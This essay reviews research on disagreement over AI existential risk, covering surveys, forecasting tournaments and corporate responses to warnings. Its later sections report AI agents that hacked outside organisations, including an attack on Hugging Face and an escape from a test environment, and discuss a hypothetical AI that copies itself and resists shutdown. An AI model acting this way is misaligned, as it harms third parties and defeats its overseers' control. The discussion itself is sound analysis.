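In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first and third experiments took place in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and Britain.

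The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three of the groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about catastrophe, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

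Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, which was larger, those who had read about catastrophe rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

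So people can take in a warning about extinction without dropping their other worries, at least while answering a questionnaire. The experiments could not show whether newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time, would do the same. They also leave open TheWrap's suggestion that nearer worries draw attention away from extinction.

In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was less capable of causing a catastrophe than of causing present harms, and less likely to do so. But they rated the two about equal in impact. That is surprising, since the end of humanity would seem to matter more than misinformation. Participants may have run out of room at the top of the scale, or they may have failed to adjust their ratings for the number of victims, as people often do.

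### What AI researchers know and believe

Experts also disagree about the warnings, which suggests that people don't discount them only because they know little about AI. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

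Participants' answers formed two clusters. In one, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", people tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the other, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", they tended to expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Many people fall between the two clusters. For example, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. They might think that a 5% risk deserves attention and that people who call it 50% are exaggerating.

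Many of these experts did not know basic AI safety terms. Field found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would also seek certain other things, such as its own survival, because they help it achieve that goal. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. For "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising systems more capable than people, 58% had at most heard the name.

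People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who weren't. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

The evidence that learning about AI safety makes people less likely to dismiss the risks is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship that also funded the survey. People can also have an idea without knowing its name. Most participants were unfamiliar with instrumental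 convergence, but 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation.

Field also tested whether a short text could change people's minds. Each participant read either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and Field could not show that any text had an effect. This is only weak evidence against ignorance as the explanation. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so only a large effect would have been visible. Participants also read for only a few minutes, which teaches much less than studying a subject.

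Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, which limits all these results. Those who replied may have been unusually interested in AI safety, in which case true familiarity among AI researchers is even lower.

### Where the arguments diverge

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of disagreements about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, in which researchers, executives and others discuss AI at length. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and sort these by type. The models then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for where their arguments conflicted.

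They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The table shows how common each type of premise was and how often it was a root of the disagreement, meaning a conflict that did not follow from another conflict. Definitions make up the small remainder.

| Type of premise | Example from the debate | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
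| Cause and effect | A personal AI assistant would block manipulation by hostile AIs | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | Countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

In Koçak and colleagues' analysis, facts were the most common type of premise, but two thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the risks are manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks that controlling a superintelligence for ever is impossible. According to the analysis, both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can correct mistakes and use good AIs against bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems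 that rewrite themselves, and argues that humanity would get no second chance after a fatal mistake.

Arguments about jobs followed a similar pattern, with forecasts alone making up nearly half of the root disagreements. Values and definitions seemed to matter more when guests discussed AI companions, because they disagreed about what counts as a real relationship. That part of the sample was small, so the difference could be chance.

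Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the results depend on how well language models interpreted what the guests said. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. But extracting an argument is easier than identifying where two arguments conflict or guessing a speaker's unstated values.

Still, the podcast study and Field's survey both suggest that experts disagree mostly because they have different views of the technology, in particular whether it will remain a tool and whether people will be able to correct its mistakes. Ignorance may explain part of the disagreement. Values appear to explain little of it, though they could matter more when people decide what to do. Two people who both put the risk at 5% may disagree about pausing AI development because one cares more about the cures AI might find and the other about the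 people it might kill.

### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Koçak and colleagues analysed the reasons people give for their beliefs, which may differ from their actual reasons. An engineer who doubts the danger because it would make her career look like a mistake is unlikely to say so on a podcast. She will probably offer a forecast or a claim about causes instead, and that is what will appear in the models.

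Yoshua Bengio is unusual in having questioned his own motives for discounting AI risk. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, and began warning publicly of catastrophe in 2023. He has since said in essays and interviews that he had come across the arguments years before but did not take them seriously, because human-level AI seemed decades away or more until ChatGPT appeared. He also suspects that he looked away because, like most people, he wanted to feel good about his work.

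His first explanation describes a forecast that he revised when he saw new evidence, as a reasonable person should. His second describes motivated reasoning. If his account is right, he already knew the arguments, so ignorance was not the main problem.

But people are often wrong about why they believed or did something. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and most often chose the pair on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had mattered. Bengio also now thinks the warnings were right, so hindsight may make his earlier doubts seem less reasonable than they were.

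Bengio's explanation, that he wanted to feel good about his work, is more believable because it is unflattering, though a story about changing one's mind can also make a warning more persuasive. It is harder to apply to other people, since LeCun and Hinton had just as much reason to want to feel good about their work. A motive all three shared cannot explain why Hinton changed his mind in the same year as Bengio while LeCun still thinks the danger is overstated.

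## Did skilled forecasters underrate AI?

A forecast can be checked once its date has passed, unlike Bengio's account of his own motives. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has collected dated forecasts about AI from experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate short-term probability forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues first used the word for the most accurate 2% of entrants in a tournament on world politics sponsored by an American intelligence research agency.

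Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve, the superforecasters by a wider margin. It is much harder to say whether they also underestimated the danger.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of disasters from causes such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They also made shorter-term forecasts, such as how well AI would score on particular tests. Over four stages, participants revised their own probabilities in discussion with a team and explained their reasoning in writing. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuading others.

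Forecasts for dates as late as 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored better the closer they came. The participants who were best at this gave lower estimates of risk. But Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, points out that the superforecasters did better only at predicting each other. They are a fairly small social group and had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so the result may not mean that better forecasters worry less.

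The table shows the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

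The experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayes' theorem prescribes, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, since the right answer about 2100 would not come soon enough to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

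Some participants had more mundane explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* also quotes his complaint that there were too many questions to argue about any of them properly. Another participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, recalled that they often waited more than a week for feedback from teammates, most of whom had anonymous usernames.

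The gap may also partly reflect who signed up and stayed. According to the same discussion, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public to give the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among people who are used to probabilities. Even a much weaker effect could matter in a dispute between estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

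### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. That September, the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI advances that later happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
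|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. By Bayes' rule, someone who started with no idea which group understood AI progress better should favour the experts by odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 after seeing one of these results. Multiplying the four ratios together would give odds of about 65 to 1, but that treats the results as independent, when the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. The experts were too cautious as well, giving each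 outcome a probability below 50%.

Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither superforecasters nor experts, taken individually, beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

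Participants expected too much of green technology, so they did not underrate new technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters were closer on both because they had expected less change than the experts. They had also expected less change in AI, where it made their forecasts less accurate than the experts'.

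The institute found almost no correlation between a participant's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimate of any long-term risk, though with so few questions it could have missed a weak relationship. The scores therefore don't help us decide whose view of extinction to trust, and they give no grounds for dismissing either the sceptics or the worried as bad forecasters.

### Eight weeks of argument

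In April and May 2023 the institute tried again to find out why the two sides disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to identify what would settle their disagreement. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other effective altruists had recommended them. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so neither group's figures represent experts in general.

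At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or unrecoverable collapse) by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant at 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

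Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that the two sides had misunderstood each other or made too little effort. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed that AI would become very capable, with the sceptics giving a 90% chance and the worried group 88% that by 2100 it would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

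They disagreed about what would happen after that. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

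The groups nearly agreed over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause severe harm within a thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, a halving of the population, and very low well-being.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow a typical gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

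A small expected change can still hide a large reaction to one of the possible answers. A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer seems. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain event will happen. The sceptic would raise the estimate to 3.37% if it did and lower it to 0.41% if it did not:

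0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

The sceptic can't expect the answer to raise the estimate on average, because it would then make sense to raise it now. But if the unlikely event happened, the estimate would more than triple. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the kind of real event that the sceptics asked for, but it does not settle this crux, because an AI escaping from a test environment is different from an AI copying itself or resisting shutdown.

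Many of the sceptics considered their own low figures worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave the warnings little weight as predictions, but both groups still gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks.

### What forecasters have said since 2025

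The institute now surveys a larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and elsewhere. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions. One of the study's co-authors, Arvind Narayanan, thinks estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

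The panel's experts and superforecasters have come to expect more from AI. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed. The superforecasters' average started lower than the experts' and rose about twice as much, as one would expect if they had been too cautious. But most people's answers changed by less than a point.

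Superforecasters' views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, seem to have changed much more. After the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. In spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most of the panel's experts and other members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Their median date for that agreement, if it happened, was 2047. Some of the difference comes from the definition of AGI, which required AI to replace human labour in general in 2022 but left out physical work in 2026. The two groups of superforecasters also weren't identical.

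AI progress has still outpaced some of the panel's short-term forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The model did so by solving five of only 15 problems, so the result is limited evidence that progress is years ahead of the forecast.

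AI progress nearly overtook one forecast from spring 2026 while the survey was still open. The survey asked about the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI can complete with an 80% success rate. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours.

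### The Riemann hypothesis and other tests

In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and only one had been solved at the time. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026.

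The proof does not yet count for the forecasts. The Clay Institute requires a solution to have been published in a qualifying outlet for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. The forecasts for 2027 will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", while those for 2030 have a good chance of resolving as "yes".

The panel's low figures came from very different reasoning. Some members relied on the two-year rule and were right about 2027. Others argued, wrongly, that AI of the current kind couldn't do creative mathematics. One expert wrote that current AI did not seem able to do such work "at all". A member who thought AI would soon prove a famous theorem, but that the prize would take years, might have given the same number as one who thought AI would never prove one.

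Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, gave a 40% chance by 2030, twice the median. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says the biggest influence on his estimate was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Many panel members with low forecasts ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. The Riemann proof came 22 months after it, from a rival company. Hassabis probably had a different problem in mind, since press reports had suggested he meant the Navier–Stokes equations. His remark still turned out to be a better guide than the panel's median, even though he had something to sell.

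The mathematics and coding results agree with the tournament's, and together they make it less likely that the panel was just unlucky. One unlikely success alone would not show that the panel was badly wrong, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

AI may also have caught up with superforecasters sooner than they expected. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that by 2028 AI would beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting test. The median expert said 2030. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial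 intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human score dates from a single round in 2024, so the superforecasters are no longer really competing. Some superforecasters had made a similar point when they predicted an early win for AI. One, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, noted that with enough attempts, some system would win by chance. The company has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that its own comparison grows less reliable over time.

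### From underrated capability to underrated danger

It is tempting to argue that people who underrated AI's abilities must have underrated the danger too. That argument skips a step. Leaving aside disasters caused by weaker systems, the risk has two parts:

chance of catastrophe = chance that very capable AI arrives × chance that it then causes a catastrophe

Tests of mathematics and programming provide much more evidence about the first part than about the second, which also depends on what the AI tries to do, who controls it and how well people defend themselves.

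Hadshar reports a survey from after the tournament that helps to separate disagreement about when AGI will arrive from disagreement about how dangerous it would be. The superforecasters who answered it had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. Asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, they raised their estimate of human extinction to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. So if the superforecasters were completely wrong to doubt that AGI would come by 2070, correcting that mistake would more than quadruple their estimate. The experts' estimate would still be six times as high, down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about how dangerous AGI would be.

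In May and June 2026, the newer panel forecast the risk, under different rates of AI progress, of a catastrophe in which AI causes more than 10% of the world's people to die within five years. Slow progress meant that AI in 2030 would be no more than a capable assistant, and rapid progress meant that it would match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table combines the conditional forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* with the overall forecasts in its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

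| Median expert's forecast of an AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | Overall | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

If AI progress is faster than these experts expect and turns out to be rapid, their own reasoning implies that the risk by 2100 is twice their overall figure of 5%. That overall figure is also less than half of what the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022. The newer panel is much larger, so the earlier experts may have been unusually worried, but the two questions were also worded differently.

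Both corrections rely on the forecasters' own estimates of the second part, which could also be wrong. Tournament participants who doubted that AI could kill everyone argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that some people live in very remote places and that humans would fight back. These are partly claims about what AI can't do, and people who misjudged AI's ability in mathematics may have misjudged it here too. Optimists and pessimists on the panel also agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

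However, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is no evidence that a system would try to harm anyone. More capable AI could also help people defend themselves and do a great deal of good in other ways. In the panel's latest published round, from June and July 2026, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, also from the institute). Anyone who underrated AI's abilities has probably underrated these benefits too.

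Someone who learns that AI is improving faster than they expected should therefore usually raise their estimate of the danger. How much they should raise it depends on how dangerous they think capable AI would be, which test scores can't settle. Someone who thinks it would probably be lethal has reason to raise their estimate a lot, while a sceptic who thinks it would almost certainly be safe has little reason to change theirs.

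Using AI forecasts doesn't solve this problem. In September 2026 the institute began publishing forecasts from four leading models. Their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times the human experts' figure, but individual estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models' good record, like the superforecasters', comes mostly from questions that were settled quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* adds that in the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened, than on ordinary ones.

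Forecasts of smaller harms will be easier to check. The panel also estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. The superforecasters gave the highest estimate, which suggests that their low estimates of extinction risk did not come from a general belief that AI is safe.

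Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event ever happened, there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance it would come by 2035. Combining the experts' medians implies roughly a 16% chance of an event by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Such an event would be strong evidence about accidents and misuse, but weaker evidence about whether AI would try to take control.

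## Why do firms carry on despite warnings, including their own?

Companies, unlike forecasters, may have to give up a profitable product if they give a warning full weight. In *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, Le Menestrel and Rode looked for patterns in the European Environment Agency's case histories and found that in virtually all of them, the companies expected to make money by carrying on. Because these histories were hand-picked, they can show how companies resist warnings but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

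### Profit, doubt and denial

Suppose a chemical earns its maker $10 million a year and does $50 million of damage to people living near the factory, and the maker expects to pay $2 million in claims. Selling the chemical makes the company $8 million better off, but society as a whole, including the company, is $40 million worse off. In Le Menestrel and Rode's account, a company that aims only to maximise profit considers harm to other people only if it might lead to lawsuits, regulation or a bad reputation. Businesses respond differently when they would suffer the harm themselves. Oyster growers at Arcachon in France strongly supported restrictions on TBT, a chemical in boat paint, because they feared for their oysters.

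Early evidence is uncertain, and some companies have worked to keep it uncertain. Exxon publicly disputed climate science after privately identifying the problem, and tobacco companies paid for new research institutes to prolong the debate about second-hand smoke. A company can create doubt without falsifying anything. Suppose a product is harmful, but a small study has only a 30% chance of detecting the harm. If the company pays for ten such studies, about seven will find no harm, and a journalist who counts them will think that most of the evidence is reassuring. But if a study of a harmless product would find harm 5% of the time by chance, then exactly three findings of harm in ten studies are about 25 times as likely for a harmful product as for a harmless one.

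Regulators could correct this, but they often depend on the company for information, and some have conflicting duties. The US Department of Energy had to produce nuclear weapons cheaply and protect the workers who handled beryllium, a toxic metal used in the weapons. Liability has limits too, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Manville, an American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with the claims against it. No AI company could pay for more than a small part of the damage from a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

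Executives may also find it painful to admit that their profits conflict with other people's health, and uncertain evidence makes motivated reasoning easy. One of Manville's presidents blamed the company's failure on denial, saying that managers at every level had been "unwilling or unable to believe" in the long-term consequences of known hazards. If that is true, they deceived themselves, unlike Exxon, which publicly contradicted its own private findings. But a company president has an obvious reason to blame self-deception rather than concealment.

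### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and it formed the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil to sell the additive. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after breathing the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Ethyl suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General called a conference the following spring. The companies argued that deaths among workers exposed to concentrated fumes did not show that exhaust would harm people in the street. That argument was reasonable at the time. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban but asked for more research.

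According to Le Menestrel and Rode, Ethyl and General Motors then carried out and paid for all the relevant studies for more than 40 years. General Motors controlled the publication of results and restricted what the US Bureau of Mines could report. Some public health specialists advised the bureau while taking consulting fees from Ethyl, and gave assurances of "complete safety". Independent critics reportedly lost their funding and received threats.

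In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for ordinary road vehicles in 1996. The doubts in 1925 about the harm from leaded petrol were partly honest, but they lasted for decades because the businesses that profited from them also decided which studies to run.

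Companies sometimes act on a warning even when it threatens their sales. In 1986 Manville, already ruined by asbestos, learned that its fibreglass might be linked to cancer. Its leaders labelled the product as possibly carcinogenic, against their lawyers' wishes. It took nearly five years to establish that the excess of cancers among fibreglass workers was too small to justify the label. The warning was probably a false alarm, but Le Menestrel and Rode report that the company benefited from acting on it.

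### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, and engineers had known for years that gas could damage them.

The original design allowed for no damage to the rings. In 1981, a ring came back eroded from the second shuttle flight, and engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, investigated. Their tests suggested that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, and the engineers expected the second ring to hold if the first failed. They classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When rings came back from later flights with worse damage, they investigated again and accepted that too. By 1985 they expected some erosion and were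 treating the worst damage a shuttle had survived as the new standard for what was safe.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and that each decision seemed reasonable in light of the one before. She had expected to find that they broke the rules to keep to a schedule.

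NASA managers mistakenly treated past successful flights as strong evidence of safety. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about one in 100,000, while working engineers thought it was closer to one in 100. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch. Even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance that all 24 flights would be safe.

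The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was warmer because they feared the cold rubber rings would seal too slowly. NASA managers challenged their data, which showed damage after warm launches as well as cold ones. But the discussion covered only flights with damaged rings. When the commission later counted all the flights, it found damage on only three of about 20 in warmer weather, but on all four below 65°F (18°C).

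Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The commission concluded that they did so to accommodate a major customer, which sounds more like commercial pressure than the gradual drift Vaughan describes. Both probably mattered. Vaughan's explanation accounts well for the years in which the shuttle kept flying despite damaged O-rings, but less well for the decision to launch after the engineers who knew the rings best had advised against it.

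AI companies could drift in a similar way. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By late September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also reported that their models had hacked outside organisations. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during a test. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, recounts that Anthropic gave Congress a similar explanation for its own incidents but later backed away from it. Even if such an explanation is correct, it may make the next incident easier to accept.

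So far, though, the companies have not treated the incidents as routine. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some tests while they added safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that it would be easy to dismiss the attack on Hugging Face because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He urged every company developing the most capable AI models to act as if the attack had happened to them.

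### Why no company wants to slow down alone

A company can fully believe a warning and still carry on if it expects its rivals to carry on too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice for itself leaves both worse off.

The table gives an example with invented numbers. Two firms compete for profits of 100, and each can either race or slow down. They share the profits equally if they make the same choice, but a firm that races while its rival slows down takes 80. A catastrophe would leave both with nothing. Its probability is 2% if both slow down, 10% if one races and 20% if both race. Each entry is a firm's average profit after accounting for this risk.

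| | Firm B slows down | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A slows down** | A gets 49, B gets 49 | A gets 18, B gets 72 |
| **Firm A races** | A gets 72, B gets 18 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

If firm B slows down, firm A gets 72 by racing and 49 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 40 by racing and 18 by slowing down. Each firm therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and get 40 each, although they would each get 49 if both slowed down.

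Firms might act differently if they feared a larger risk. If one racing firm were enough to create a risk above about 39%, A's average profit from racing alone would fall below the 49 it would make if both firms slowed down, so A would rather slow down as long as B did too. But A might still race if it expected B to, because slowing down alone would give up most of the profit and remove only part of the risk. At a 10% risk, each firm gains by breaking an agreement to slow down, so somebody has to enforce it. At a 40% risk, a reliable way for the firms to check on each other might be enough.

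The table counts only the firms' own profits, but a catastrophe would also kill people who own no shares. It also treats slowing down as all or nothing, although a firm can choose a short delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says American AI companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. If so, a six-week delay would use up a good part of a company's lead, and a year's delay could put it behind.

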